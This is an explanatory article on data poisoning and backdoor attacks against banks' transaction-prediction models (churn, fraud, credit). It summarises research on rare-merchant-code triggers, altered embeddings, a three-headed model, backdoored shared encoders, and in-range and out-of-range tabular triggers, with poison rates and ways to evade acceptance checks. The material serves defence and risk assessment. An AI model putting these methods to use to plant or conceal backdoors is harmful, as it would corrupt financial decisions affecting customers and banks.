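# Data poisoning and backdoors in financial transaction-prediction models

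## Transaction-prediction models and where their data can be altered

A transaction-prediction model estimates something about a customer from their payment history. Banks and payment firms use these models to judge which customers are about to leave, which payments are fraudulent and which borrowers will stop repaying. *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report from the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, describes lenders that score credit with decision trees and neural networks they build themselves or get from outside firms. It also describes payment providers that apply machine learning to transactions in real time.

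All of these models learn from records of past customers whose outcome the bank already knows. Anyone who can alter those records can carry out data poisoning, which means deliberately changing the data a model learns from so that it later makes the errors the attacker wants. If the attack makes the model less accurate overall, the bank will probably notice. But a careful attacker causes errors only in chosen cases, so the accuracy figures the bank checks before approving a model can still look normal.

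### From a card payment to a retention offer

Churn is the industry term for customers leaving. A churn model is a convenient example to follow from end to end because it has few parts, and most of them also appear in fraud and credit models.

Transaction-prediction models are trained on lists of payments. Each payment has a time, an amount, a currency and a merchant category code (MCC), a standard code for the kind of business paid, such as 5411 for a supermarket or 5912 for a pharmacy. There are about a thousand of these codes. Suppose a bank takes each customer's payments from January to June as the input. If the customer makes no payment between July and September, the bank records the outcome as "left"; otherwise it records "stayed". This outcome is the label, and an input with its label makes one training record.

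Training adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. Given a new customer's payments, the trained model returns a score, say 0.73, which the bank treats as the chance that this customer will leave. If the bank sets a threshold of 0.6, this customer gets a retention offer, perhaps a year without card fees, and a customer with a score of 0.55 gets nothing. An attacker therefore needs to move a score only far enough to cross the threshold.

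A model can receive payments in one of two forms. The first is the transaction sequence, which lists a single customer's transactions in time order. Ermilova, Kovtun and colleagues (2024), in *Hiding Backdoors within Event Sequence Data via Poisoning Attacks*, built churn models on such sequences from public bank data, keeping only the merchant codes and their order. Each code becomes a token, like a word in a language model. An embedding layer turns each token into a list of 128 numbers, an encoder condenses the whole sequence into one vector, and a final linear layer converts that vector into a probability for each class. The churn data covered 3,890 customers, each with 10 to 200 payments (median 89), and contained 344 distinct codes.

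Before any tampering, the four architectures correctly predicted whether a customer had left for 55% to 64% of customers. About half of the customers had left, so random guessing would have been right about 50% of the time. This low accuracy matters for security because a few planted errors are hard to notice when a model is already wrong about more than a third of ordinary customers.

The other shape is a table with one row per customer and columns such as payments in the last 30 days, days since the last payment, average amount, years with the bank, and perhaps an income band from a data broker. Most of these columns summarize the raw payments and so lose detail. An odd payment that would be a separate token in a sequence may disappear into a monthly count. But a table usually also has columns that don't depend on the customer's spending, such as a branch number, and a staff member or supplier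 may be able to set those to any value.

The shape of the data also limits how an attacker can change it. Merchant codes, for example, are discrete, so an attacker can't adjust one by a small amount. Ermilova and colleagues point out that methods that add a small amount to every element of a time series do not fit such data. An attacker who works on sequences therefore adds whole transactions instead.

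### Poisoning, backdoors and evasion

If an attacker has altered or added *n* of the *N* records in a training set, the poison rate is *n*/*N*, where *N* includes the added records. Label flipping changes only the recorded outcome of a training record, while clean-label poisoning changes only the other values.

A model with a backdoor has learned to give the attacker's chosen output when a trigger is present and normal output otherwise. The trigger can be a value, code, phrase or combination of values. In a churn model, it might be one payment at a kind of business that hardly any customer uses.

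Two figures describe a backdoored model. Clean accuracy is its accuracy on inputs without a trigger, and attack success rate is the share of triggered or targeted inputs that receive the attacker's chosen output. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) wrote attack success rate as a probability, Pr(*f*(*x*) = *t*), where *f* is the model, *x* an input with the trigger and *t* the attacker's target label. They aimed for a rate above 90% while keeping accuracy on normal inputs high.

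Their experiments were on face recognition, and adding about 50 images to a training set of some 600,000 was enough, a poison rate below 0.01%. Ermilova and colleagues used a rate of 10%. Neither figure transfers to a given bank's model. The number of poisoned records deserves as much attention as the rate, because 10% is 389 records for 3,890 customers but 100,000 for a million.

Some poisoning attacks use no trigger. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack catalogue of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes backdoors from availability poisoning, which degrades the model for everyone, and from targeted poisoning, which changes the model's answer on a few selected cases without altering those cases. It notes that ordinary performance monitoring usually detects availability poisoning because the metrics fall so far.

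The Financial Stability Board's definition of data poisoning covers only attacks that gradually undermine a model's performance by feeding biased or incorrect data into training. A bank that based its controls on this definition would watch for falling accuracy and could miss a backdoor, which need not lower accuracy.

Evasion, which is often confused with a backdoor attack, alters only the input at prediction time. For example, a customer who has noticed that people who stop buying groceries on the card tend to receive offers might pay cash at the supermarket for a month. The model then responds to a pattern learned from untampered data. In a backdoor attack, the rare merchant code means "about to leave" only because of earlier tampering. Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that need control of both the training data and the data at prediction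 time. Retraining from scratch on trusted data removes a backdoor but doesn't prevent this customer's evasion, because the pattern the customer exploits is real.

An example with ten customers shows how a backdoored model can keep its accuracy on clean data. Four customers will leave and six will stay. The bank has a reference model, which it trained separately on trusted data, and a suspect model with a backdoor triggered by a single payment under a rare code. The attacker wants the suspect model to output "leave" because customers predicted to leave receive the retention offer.

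| Customers | What they go on to do | Reference model | Backdoored model, no trigger | Backdoored model, trigger added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | Leave | Leave | Leave | Leave |
| D | Leaves | Stay | Stay | Leave |
| E, F, G, H, I | Stay | Stay | Stay | Leave |
| J | Stays | Leave | Leave | Leave |

Without the trigger, both models get D and J wrong and the other eight customers right, so both have a clean accuracy of 80%. Once the rare payment is added to the records of the six customers who will stay, the backdoored model gets all six wrong, an attack success rate of 100%.

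J would have received the offer anyway, so even a sound model can have an attack success rate of one in six. The rate is therefore informative only when compared with the reference model's rate on the same inputs. A tester who adds the trigger to all ten customers will measure 40% accuracy, because the predictions for the four real leavers happen to be correct. A model that is simply bad could have the same accuracy, so the better clue is that all ten outputs are identical.

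An ordinary test set is unlikely to expose the problem. If one customer in 10,000 ever pays under the rare code, a test on 5,000 customers will probably include no such payment. If it does include one, the resulting error would be one more among roughly 1,800 others, judging by the accuracy of the best churn model that Ermilova and colleagues trained. A bank might also check a delivered model by scoring held-out customers and comparing the predictions with those of the model already approved. The backdoored model in the table matches its reference in all ten cases. Ermilova and colleagues describe this check and designed their attacks to pass it, with results that varied by dataset and architecture.

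### Who can write to which data

The defender's first task is to list every field that enters the training set and every field the model reads when it scores a customer, then note which people, firms and programs can change each one and whether a log would record the change. This requires no machine learning. The U.S. Treasury's *Managing Artificial Intelligence Specific Cybersecurity Risks In The Financial Services Sector* correctly warns that data poisoning can happen at any stage of AI development, but this doesn't tell a model owner where to begin. *When AI Meets Wall Street*, a survey of attacks on financial AI by Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), is more specific and divides data poisoning by whether the attacker alters labels, alters feature values or adds whole records. For a bank, it is more practical to sort attacks by how the attacker gains access to the data.

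| Route | What the attacker can change | What stays out of reach | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactions made by customers or merchants | Where, when and how much the customer pays; a merchant may also misdescribe its business and so obtain a different code | Other customers' records, the rule that produces labels, the model itself | A trigger at prediction time; also a few training records, true in every field, if the bank later trains on these accounts |
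| Outcome labels | The recorded "left" or "stayed", through staff access, a compromised import or an outside labelling firm | The payments behind the label | Wrong answers for a chosen group of customers; a backdoor, if the flipped records share a code or value |
| Purchased or shared data | Whole records with their labels, or extra columns about the bank's own customers | The bank's own ledger; records from other suppliers | Trigger and false label planted together; control of the trigger in use as well, if the bank reads the same feed live |
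| Outside trainer or pretrained model | Training data, labels, training code and the model's parameters | Test data that the bank keeps to itself; customers' later payments | The widest choice of backdoors, with nothing to find in the bank's own data |
| Live table that the model reads | Feature values at the moment of scoring; for some models, labelled example rows too | The parameters of a model already trained | Changed decisions one customer at a time; poisoning as well, if the bank later trains on the same table |

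The label in a churn model needs the closest scrutiny because it is derived from the customer's later behavior rather than entered by hand. A customer can get the label "left" only by not using the card for three months, which makes the label true. An insider with write access to the outcome table can assign the same label to any number of customers almost instantly, but those customers' continued payments will contradict it. A data supplier can fabricate both the payments and the outcomes, and the bank has no ledger of its own to check them against.

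These differences determine which audits work. If the bank recomputes "left" from the July to September payments and compares the result with the stored label, it will catch the insider but not the customer, who has falsified nothing. Somebody could open a batch of accounts, use them normally apart from one payment under a rare code, and then let them go quiet. The model could learn to associate the rare code with leaving even though every label was correct. Vassilev and colleagues consider clean-label attacks more realistic, because outsiders often do not control labels, but add that they typically need more poisoned records.

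The customer is limited by the number of accounts an attack needs. At the 10% rate of the churn experiments, a bank with a million customers in its training set would have to miss 100,000 such accounts, each with months of plausible spending. An organised group could manage 50 accounts, the number of images used in the face recognition work. But Chen and colleagues chose the labels of those images freely, and a face image offers far more room for a distinctive pattern than a list of merchant codes. A bank would have to test its own churn model to find out whether a few dozen honest-looking accounts could change its predictions.

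Chen and colleagues considered an insider the most likely attacker. In their setting, one compromised member of the data collection team could carry out the attack without knowing anything about the model or the rest of the training data. Banks have long dealt with dishonest staff and have controls for it (separate duties, a second approval, logs that the person cannot edit). These controls may well cover the ledger but not the tables the data science team uses for training, so it is worth checking how far they extend.

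A bank can inspect much less of a model that comes from a supplier. The supplier may have altered the training code or the network's structure, which even a complete audit of the training data would not reveal. Vassilev and colleagues call designing models that withstand supply-chain poisoning a critical open problem. The Financial Stability Board also warns that outside providers may change the model underlying a service without adequate notice. The bank's record of who has write access can therefore be out of date within a month of purchase.

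Shared training is closer to this route than to purchased data. In federated learning, several institutions train one model together by exchanging updates to its parameters, without sharing their customer records. A dishonest partner can send false updates directly. Zeng and colleagues list six kinds of training-stage attack for finance, three of which work this way.

For a conventional model, tampering with the live table is mostly a matter of evasion. A tabular foundation model can also be poisoned there. This is a pretrained model that predicts a row's label from labelled rows supplied with the query, called context rows, without training on the task. The context rows serve as a training set, so anyone who can edit them can poison the model's answers without waiting for a training run.

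A backdoor needs someone to plant the trigger during training and someone to present it at scoring time, so access to training and access to scoring inputs are most dangerous in combination. A customer with a friend in the data team has both, as does a supplier whose feed is used for training and scoring. An outside trainer with no account at the bank can plant a backdoor but can't use it until an accomplice becomes a customer, which is fairly easy at a retail bank. Once the bank has listed everyone with write access, it should first tighten control over any person or firm that appears on both the training and scoring sides.

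### Has anyone done this to a bank?

As of October 2026, there seems to be no publicly documented case of anyone poisoning a transaction-prediction model in live use at a bank or payment firm. The available examples are experiments and invented scenarios. The examples of training-stage attacks that Zeng and colleagues tabulate come from research papers, and the Financial Stability Board defines poisoning in its list of threats without citing an incident.

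Vassilev and colleagues describe three documented cases of poisoning outside finance. In 2016 Twitter users corrupted Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to mistrain its spam filter. On VirusTotal, a service that classifies malicious software, somebody submitted many near-copies of one ransomware family until the service misclassified it. All three systems kept updating themselves on material that strangers sent in. A bank that retrains every month on data from its latest customers does something similar, but it updates more slowly, and a bank account is harder to open than an email account.

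The closest case with a reported financial loss comes from MITRE, the American non-profit that runs ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. MITRE reports that an attack on a face recognition system used by a foreign tax authority led to losses of over $77 million. The attack did not involve a transaction model, and MITRE calls it "adversarial", which can mean evasion as well as poisoning. The case suggests little more than that criminals will attack a model when enough money is at stake.

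Some published incident reports are fictional training material. A Nexus SecOps exercise describes "Pinnacle Financial Group", a made-up bank whose poisoned credit model approves 847 fraudulent loans worth $31.2 million in six weeks. The bank's web domain is one reserved for examples. The exercise can help teams rehearse a response, but its figures are invented and can't support a risk estimate.

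The lack of a public case should reassure banks only a little, because victims have good reason to keep quiet and a working backdoor leaves few signs. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 people who work with machine learning and found that some had met poisoning or evasion in practice, in incidents that the media never covered. The survey is weak evidence about banks, because only about 5% of respondents (some seven people) worked in finance and insurance. The answers are also self-reports from volunteers, many of whom the researchers had approached through online communities. Grosse and colleagues conclude that attacks on machine learning are less common than ordinary security incidents. Vassilev and colleagues offer one explanation, which is that poisoning requires some control over training and is hard to carry out in the real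 world. An attacker who already has that much access to a bank may well find quicker ways to exploit it.

According to *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), the number of organisations vulnerable to poisoning is unknown in practice because it depends on whether outsiders can access the training data. A single bank can more easily assess its own exposure by checking who can write to its training tables.

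## Backdoors in churn models built on transaction sequences

An attacker who can write to a bank's training table may still fail to plant a working backdoor in a model that reads only merchant codes. The most detailed evidence comes from experiments that Ermilova and colleagues published in 2023 and revised in 2024. One rare code at the end of a customer's history produced the prediction the attacker wanted more than 80% of the time with some combinations of data and model, but had almost no effect with others.

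Besides the churn data, the experiments used two larger public datasets. One covers 29,862 customers with a median of 863 payments each, and the model predicts which of two age groups a customer belongs to. The other covers 721,580 customers with a median of 70 payments each, and the model predicts whether a customer is married.

They trained four kinds of encoder on each dataset. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) reads the codes in order and updates a running summary. An LSTM with attention also draws on earlier stages of that summary. A convolutional network scans windows of 2 to 19 neighbouring codes, and a Transformer compares every code with every other. The figures below are averages over five runs of each experiment.

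### How a rare merchant code becomes a trigger

Each merchant code has its own row of numbers in the embedding layer, and training changes a row only when its code appears in a training sequence. Thousands of customers with varied outcomes shape the row for supermarkets, but training barely changes the row for a code that only three customers have used. An attacker who appends this rare code to 150 more sequences and labels all 150 customers as "left" largely determines the row's contents.

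The single trigger row must outweigh perhaps a hundred ordinary payments. The Transformer and the convolutional network both keep only the largest values when they condense a sequence into a vector, so one row with large numbers can dominate the result. In an LSTM, the last payment is the last to change the vector. The output layer computes a weighted sum *z* of the vector's values, and the customer's score, the predicted chance of leaving, is 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). For example, an ordinary customer with *z* = −0.4 scores 0.40 and gets no retention offer if the threshold is 0.6. If the trigger adds 3 to *z*, the same customer scores 0.93 and gets the offer.

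That account is an inference from the architectures, since Ermilova and colleagues measured outcomes, not internal steps. But their comparison of common and rare codes fits it. On the churn data, a trigger needed only one or two codes if each made up at most 0.1% of all payments. It needed three or four moderately common codes, or four or five common ones (at least 1% of payments each), depending on the model. Merging rare codes into one category therefore makes the attack harder but doesn't prevent it, because a short run of ordinary purchases can also serve as a trigger.

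The position of the trigger mattered in some models. On the age data, an LSTM responded only when the trigger came at the very end of the sequence, while on the churn data the trigger worked anywhere. The 2023 version of the paper reports that position made almost no difference for the convolutional network. Where the trigger has to come last, an attacker must make the payment just before the bank scores the account, because a later transaction, such as a bus fare, could stop the trigger from working.

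A customer who can't find a shop with the right category code might find a merchant willing to report that code falsely. *Merchant Category Identification Using Credit Card Transactions* (2020) presents a system for catching merchants who report a false category to the payment company, and describes this as the actual business problem. The difficulty of obtaining a rare code therefore depends on how well the payment company checks the categories merchants report.

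### Three ways to plant the backdoor

Ermilova and colleagues tested three strategies, which need very different access.

| Strategy | What the attacker changes | Access needed | Where a bank could find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned sequences | A tenth of the training sequences, with their labels | Training data, including outcomes | The training data |
| Altered embeddings | Two rows of the embedding table in a finished model | A copy of the model, and the ability to replace the one in use | The parameter file, compared with the approved one |
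| Three-headed model | The network's structure and training, plus poisoned sequences | Control over how the model is built | The network's structure |

Of the attacks, only the one using poisoned sequences relies purely on data poisoning. The attacker picks the two rarest codes and reserves one for each class. In a random 10% of the training sequences, the attacker appends the code reserved for that customer's class and reverses the label. In these sequences, one code always accompanies a false "left" and the other a false "stayed". The bank then creates the backdoor itself by training the model on this data as usual. Using a pair of codes as each trigger gave more consistent results than using single codes. The model still didn't learn the backdoor in some runs, especially with the Transformer on the churn data and the convolutional network on both the churn and age data.

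To alter the embeddings, the attacker starts from a finished clean model, freezes everything except the embedding-table rows for the two rare codes, and trains those rows on poisoned sequences. In the churn model, this changes 256 of the table's 44,032 numbers. According to the 2023 version, the attacker then swaps the altered table into the model in use. The attacker doesn't need to alter the bank's own training data, and the score of a customer who never used either code can't change. A bank that keeps a cryptographic fingerprint of the approved file would detect the swap, but not changes a supplier made before delivery.

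The three-headed model has three output layers on top of one Transformer encoder. A clean head produces ordinary predictions, a poisoned head produces the attacker's chosen outputs, and a detector head selects which of the two the bank sees. The attacker trains all three together by minimizing the sum of their errors. This method requires control of the architecture, which few people outside the model team or a supplier would have. Anyone who reads through the network's structure should notice the two extra output layers and the switch between them, which a churn model does not need. However, the bank cannot inspect the structure if the supplier runs the model and returns only scores.

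### How often the triggers worked

To score an attack, Ermilova and colleagues added a trigger to every test customer, reversed every label and measured accuracy against the reversed labels. This score is easy to misread because it counts as successes the customers the model would have misclassified without the trigger. A model with clean accuracy *a* that is unaffected by the trigger scores 1 − *a*. The clean churn Transformer had an accuracy of 0.641, so an attack with no effect would score about 0.36.

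The table gives that no-effect score and then the score after the attack with altered embeddings.

| Encoder | Churn | Age group | Marital status |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.452 → 0.534 | 0.416 → 0.764 | 0.368 → 0.863 |
| LSTM with attention | 0.378 → 0.408 | 0.368 → 0.598 | 0.368 → 0.815 |
| Convolutional network | 0.366 → 0.661 | 0.372 → 0.477 | 0.377 → 0.836 |
| Transformer | 0.359 → 0.668 | 0.363 → 0.650 | 0.371 → 0.844 |

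On churn, the attack had a large effect on the Transformer but still failed for one customer in three. For the LSTM with attention, the gain of 0.03 is smaller than the spread between runs (0.044) and may be noise. The marital-status models were much easier to subvert. Their dataset is also by far the largest, so a 10% poison rate means about 72,000 sequences, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to attribute the models' greater vulnerability to size.

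The 2024 text lists the LSTM with attention and the convolutional network as protected on both the churn and age data. The results don't support this, because the convolutional network went from 0.366 to 0.661 on churn. The 2023 wording fits the results better, since it lists the LSTM with attention for churn and the convolutional network for age.

The poisoned head of the three-headed model has the highest scores, at 0.989 on churn, 0.948 on age and 0.999 on marital status. The model can barely tell customers who leave from those who stay, yet it misclassifies almost 99% of them when the trigger is present. This is probably because each class has its own trigger. A test customer who will stay is given the code for "left", so the head only has to respond to the last two codes and can ignore the other payments. The 0.989 therefore measures how reliably the head responds to the trigger, which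 is what matters to an attacker, who already knows which answer they want.

The score is also for the poisoned head alone. In the complete model, the detector must first recognize the trigger, and its accuracy on churn was 0.994. If half of the detector's test inputs carried a trigger and every error was a missed trigger, the complete model would still give the attacker's answer for at least 97% of triggered customers.

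Some of the marital-status figures look like copying errors. The clean-test accuracies of the clean and poisoned heads, 0.641 and 0.634, are identical to the churn figures, including the spread between runs. The plain LSTM's reported clean accuracy is 0.632, but it ranked customers at about chance level (its area under the ROC curve was 0.508, and guessing gives 0.5). Its average F1 score, a combined measure of false alarms and missed cases, was 0.133, but with equal classes an accuracy of 0.632 would require an F1 of at least 0.42. If this LSTM was guessing, its no-effect score was 0.5 and the rise to 0.863 is smaller than the table suggests.

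### Would the bank notice a swapped model?

Ermilova and colleagues call an attack concealed if the poisoned model behaves like a separately trained clean model on customers without a trigger. They measured this with label agreement, the share of customers to whom both models give the same label, and Spearman correlation, which compares how the two models rank customers by score. For *n* customers without ties, the correlation is 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between a customer's two ranks. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they have no relation.

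Correlation and label agreement can give different results. Suppose a clean model scores four customers at 0.42, 0.46, 0.52 and 0.58, and a suspect model scores each of them 0.05 higher. The order is the same, so the correlation is 1. But the second customer now scores 0.51, above a threshold of 0.5, so label agreement is only 75%. A bank that sends offers to its 1,000 highest-scoring customers should care more about correlation, and one that uses a fixed threshold should care more about agreement.

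| Dataset | Measure | Plain poisoned Transformer | Three-headed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Churn | Label agreement | 0.623 | 0.810 |
| Churn | Spearman correlation | 0.322 | 0.828 |
| Age group | Label agreement | 0.752 | 0.710 |
| Age group | Spearman correlation | 0.704 | 0.772 |
| Marital status | Label agreement | 0.874 | 0.888 |
| Marital status | Spearman correlation | 0.903 | 0.919 |

Ermilova and colleagues conclude that the three-headed design makes a poisoned model resemble a clean one significantly more closely. This is plainly true on churn, but label agreement got worse on the age data, and the gains on marital status are about the size of the spread between runs. They also trained an ordinary poisoned model with a penalty for departing from the clean model's probabilities, which raised both measures somewhat and made the backdoor stronger.

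The comparison has no baseline, because the paper does not report how closely two clean models agree. Two models that are each right 64.1% of the time and make unrelated errors would agree on 54% of customers (0.641² + 0.359²). Two clean models would probably agree more often than that, since both would get many of the same difficult customers wrong, but these figures don't show whether 0.810 is suspiciously low. A bank can measure the baseline for its own model by training it several times from different random starting points, which it needs to do anyway before using a reference model as an acceptance test.

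How hard an attack is to detect also depends on what the bank expects. If the bank believes the model hasn't changed since last week, the three-headed churn model is detectable because it gives 19 customers in 100 a different label. If the bank expects a freshly retrained model, it might not find a difference of that size suspicious. Altered embeddings go undetected in both cases, as long as no test customer has used the two rare codes. In all twelve combinations of dataset and encoder, clean accuracy was the same to three decimal places before and after the alteration.

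### From the experiments to a working bank

These churn models are weak, and none of the clean ones got much above 64% accuracy. Many customers presumably sit close to the decision threshold, where a small change in the score is enough to change the predicted label. A more accurate model might resist a trigger better, or it might learn the trigger just as readily. The experiments can't show which, because they included no such model.

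The equal classes help hide the attack. When half the customers leave, reversing the labels of a random tenth keeps the split at half and half. At a bank where 5% of customers leave, the same attack would raise the recorded share of leavers to 14%, and someone would surely ask why churn had almost tripled. To avoid notice, an attacker would have to poison far fewer records, and the success rates above might not hold with so few.

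The models also used only merchant codes. The datasets come from *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records* (Fursov, Morozov and colleagues, 2021), where each transaction has a code, an amount and a time. A model that uses all three has more legitimate information, but it also gives an attacker more ways to build a trigger, such as combining a common code with an odd amount. Which effect would be larger is unknown.

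No independent group appears to have repeated the experiments as of October 2026. *TimeGuard* (2026), a paper on defending forecasting models, lists several backdoor attacks on time series. Those aimed at classifiers insert a pattern into physiological or activity signals, which vary smoothly, unlike merchant codes, so they support the experiments' findings only in a general way. It seems safe to believe that a merchant code can carry a backdoor, but it would be unwise to assume that any of the reported success rates would hold at a particular bank.

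### One pretrained encoder behind many models

Ermilova and colleagues attacked one model for one task at a time. In 2025 and 2026, however, several payment firms and banks described pretraining one large encoder on unlabelled payment histories and building many prediction models on it. Pretraining needs no outcome labels, because the encoder learns by filling in hidden parts of a history or predicting what comes next.

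In *PRAGMA*, for example, Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues (2026) pretrained Revolut's encoder on 24 billion events from 26 million users and tested it on six tasks, including credit scoring, fraud detection and product recommendation. For each task, they either froze the encoder and trained a small output layer, or adjusted 2–4% of the parameters. They report that one shared system could replace many separate models without a loss of accuracy.

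Visa's model, described in *TREASURE* (Yeh, Saini and colleagues, 2025), detects abnormal behaviour by itself and also supplies vectors to other models. Ant International has scaled its models up to about 7 billion parameters. *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that over four months on the company's live platform, the loss rate was 37.88% lower than with the existing model. Such models are appealing because, as *TRIDENT-Seq* (2026) from the same group explains, confirmed fraud outcomes are scarce, slow to arrive and specific to each business, whereas one encoder pretrained on unlabelled histories could serve every business.

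No published experiment seems to have planted a backdoor in any of these transaction encoders, so the effect of sharing an encoder on the risk has to be inferred, mostly from research on images. *BadEncoder* (2021) reports that classifiers built for different tasks on a backdoored image encoder all inherited its backdoor. Further training on clean data may do little to remove the backdoor. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (2025), a backdoored image encoder still had an average attack success rate of 94.17% after fine-tuning on 30,000 clean images. Time series may behave similarly, since *BadTime* (2025) cites earlier work in which backdoors in pretrained time-series classifiers carried over to later tasks.

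The altered-embedding attack seems to fit Revolut's encoder best. The encoder gives each merchant code a single token, and Ostroukhov and colleagues kept rare values in the vocabulary. To adapt the encoder to a task, they adjust its attention and feed-forward layers but not its embedding table. A tampered row for a rare code would therefore pass unchanged into the credit model, the fraud model and all the others. No one has tested whether it would still affect their decisions.

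Other model designs would be vulnerable in different ways. Yeh and colleagues map infrequent merchants and other rare entities to shared identifiers, so a rare value would not have its own row. But they treat a field as high-cardinality only if it has more than 1,024 distinct values, and there are about a thousand merchant codes, so the codes may well not be merged. The version of Nubank's credit model in *Your Spending Needs Attention* (Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2025) uses amounts, dates and the text of payment descriptions, so a trigger there would more likely be a phrase.

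A shared backdoor would not necessarily do what the attacker wants in every task. If the trigger shifts any customer's vector towards those of people who have stopped using their card, the churn model would predict "left". The credit model might predict higher or lower risk from the same vector, depending on how dormant customers repaid in the past. An attacker who targets one decision could therefore cause unintended errors in others, and those errors might expose the attack.

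An attacker can compromise an encoder by poisoning its unlabelled pretraining data or by changing its parameters directly, and *The Platonic Defense* (2026), a paper on protecting image encoders, cites working attacks of both kinds. Pretraining data has no outcome labels to falsify, so recomputing labels from the ledger would not detect the poisoning. A large dataset gives some protection, since a 10% poison rate on Revolut's data would mean poisoning 2.6 million users' histories, although nobody knows how few would be enough. Changing a few rows in a parameter file takes the same effort however large the training set was.

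Sharing an encoder can also make poisoned task data harder to find. In *Secure Transfer Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested six detection methods on image classifiers whose owners had trained only the output layer. The encoder produced similar vectors for poisoned and clean examples. Against one standard attack, the best method reduced the success rate from 92% to 59% and clean accuracy from 85% to 78%. Zhang and colleagues also consider a supplier who provides both the encoder and the training data and plants the same trigger in each. Cleaning only the encoder or only the data may then leave the backdoor working.

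The more widely a firm shares an encoder, the more models it would affect if poisoned. Nubank pretrained the credit model for its second market entirely on that market's transactions, so poisoned data in one country would not enter the other country's encoder. Where several models share a poisoned encoder, the bank would have to replace it and then retrain and retest every model that depends on it. A bank should control access to a shared encoder and its pretraining data as strictly as the encoder's most sensitive use requires, even if the first team to adopt it only wants to recommend products.

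## Backdoors and flipped labels in tables of customer features

Many churn, fraud and credit models use a table with one row per customer instead of a transaction sequence, so an attacker who can write to the table has to build a trigger from values in its columns. In experiments, such triggers have worked on neural networks and boosted decision trees, sometimes with a few dozen altered rows.

### Why a table needs a different trigger

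Much of the research on backdoors concerns images, where a trigger can be a small patch of pixels. All pixels share one scale, and a slight change to any of them still leaves a valid picture. *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* (Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023, revised 2025) explains why this doesn't carry over to tables.

Each column in a table has its own type and range. A customer's age might run from 18 to 100 and the balance into the millions, while the account type has only four possible values. Categories are also mutually exclusive. Software often stores four account types as four columns of zeros and ones, with exactly one 1 in each row, so a row with two 1s is invalid and easy to find. The order of the columns has no meaning, so a table has no equivalent of the patch of neighboring pixels that can serve as a trigger in an image. One column can also matter so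 much that changing it alters the prediction of a model without a backdoor. For example, a sound credit model may predict lower risk when income is higher.

An out-of-range trigger uses a value that no real row contains. Pleiter and colleagues set it to the column's maximum plus 10% of the column's range, so if "years with the bank" runs from 0 to 60, the trigger is 66. A rule that rejects values outside the known range will catch it.

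An in-range trigger uses only values that real customers have, so each value passes a range check. Pleiter and colleagues built one by setting three important columns to their most common values, after checking that no clean row contained all three together.

Such a combination is harder to find in some tables than in others. Suppose 40% of a bank's customers have a standard account, 30% live in its largest region and 25% fall in the middle income band. If the columns are independent, 3% of customers (0.4 × 0.3 × 0.25), or 30,000 in a million, have all three values. A backdoor triggered by that combination would activate for so many ordinary customers that the bank might notice. Less common values would suit the attacker better, as would columns such as the exact balance, where few customers share even the most common value.

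Columns that summarize payments are a poor place for a trigger if the bank checks them against its ledger. For example, a row that records 12 payments in the last 30 days is wrong if the ledger contains three. The bank has no similar record to check an income band from a data broker against.

### How many rows a backdoor needs

Pleiter and colleagues assumed an attacker who can read the training data and alter some of it but doesn't know which model the victim will train. They attacked three neural networks that they class as transformers (TabNet, SAINT and FT-Transformer), another neural network, DeepFM, and XGBoost. XGBoost builds decision trees one after another, each correcting errors left by earlier ones.

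One of their four public datasets is financial, a loan dataset with 589,000 rows and 68 columns. The others cover forest types (581,000 rows), particle physics (11 million) and astronomy (100,000). The clean models were right about only 66% or 67% of loans, so here too, planted errors could go unnoticed among the many ordinary ones.

| Attack | Poison rate | Usual attack success rate | Weaker results |
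|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-range value in one column, label changed | 3%, even in the least effective column | About 100% | One combination of model and dataset |
| Lowest or highest value in each of three columns, label changed | 0.4% or less | About 100% | SAINT on astronomy |
| Most common value in each of three columns, label changed | Up to 3% | About 100% | SAINT on astronomy, 90% on average; DeepFM on loans, 81% to 99% across five runs |
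| Out-of-range value in one column, label unchanged | Varies | Above 90% in most experiments | SAINT on forest types and astronomy; XGBoost on forest types, 83% |

Clean accuracy hardly changed in most of these experiments. The choice of column mattered only at very low poison rates, where one column could need at least 20 times as many poisoned rows as another. Using two or three columns instead of one helped the attack a little, but the benefit faded above a poison rate of about 0.5%.

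The particle physics results make the in-range attack look more effective than it was. Pleiter and colleagues found that even a clean model usually predicted the target class when given the attack's trigger values.

On the forest data, the out-of-range attack on TabNet needed a poison rate of 0.01%, or 37 rows, which one person could edit by hand in an afternoon. The clean-label version needed 121 rows, about three times as many. The poison rates aren't directly comparable, because the clean-label rate of nearly 2% is a share of only the 6,075 training rows in the target class.

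Clean-label poisoning probably needs more rows than label flipping because the trigger is less useful for predicting the labels. When an attacker writes "will repay" on the row of a customer who defaulted, only the trigger accounts for the label. If the customer really did repay, other columns already point to repayment, so the model learns to rely less on the trigger.

The 37-row attack is also the easiest to catch, because it uses an impossible value. A trigger made of common values would require altering far more rows. At a 3% rate, an attacker would have to alter about 11,300 of roughly 377,000 training rows, if Pleiter and colleagues split the loan data in the same proportion as the forest data. Simple range checks at a bank may therefore force an attacker to alter thousands of rows instead of dozens.

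Their clean-label test doesn't settle whether customers could plant a backdoor through honest-looking accounts, because it used an out-of-range value that no customer could produce by ordinary behaviour. They did not test an attack with both correct labels and in-range values, which would be much harder to detect in an audit.

### Triggers that include categorical columns

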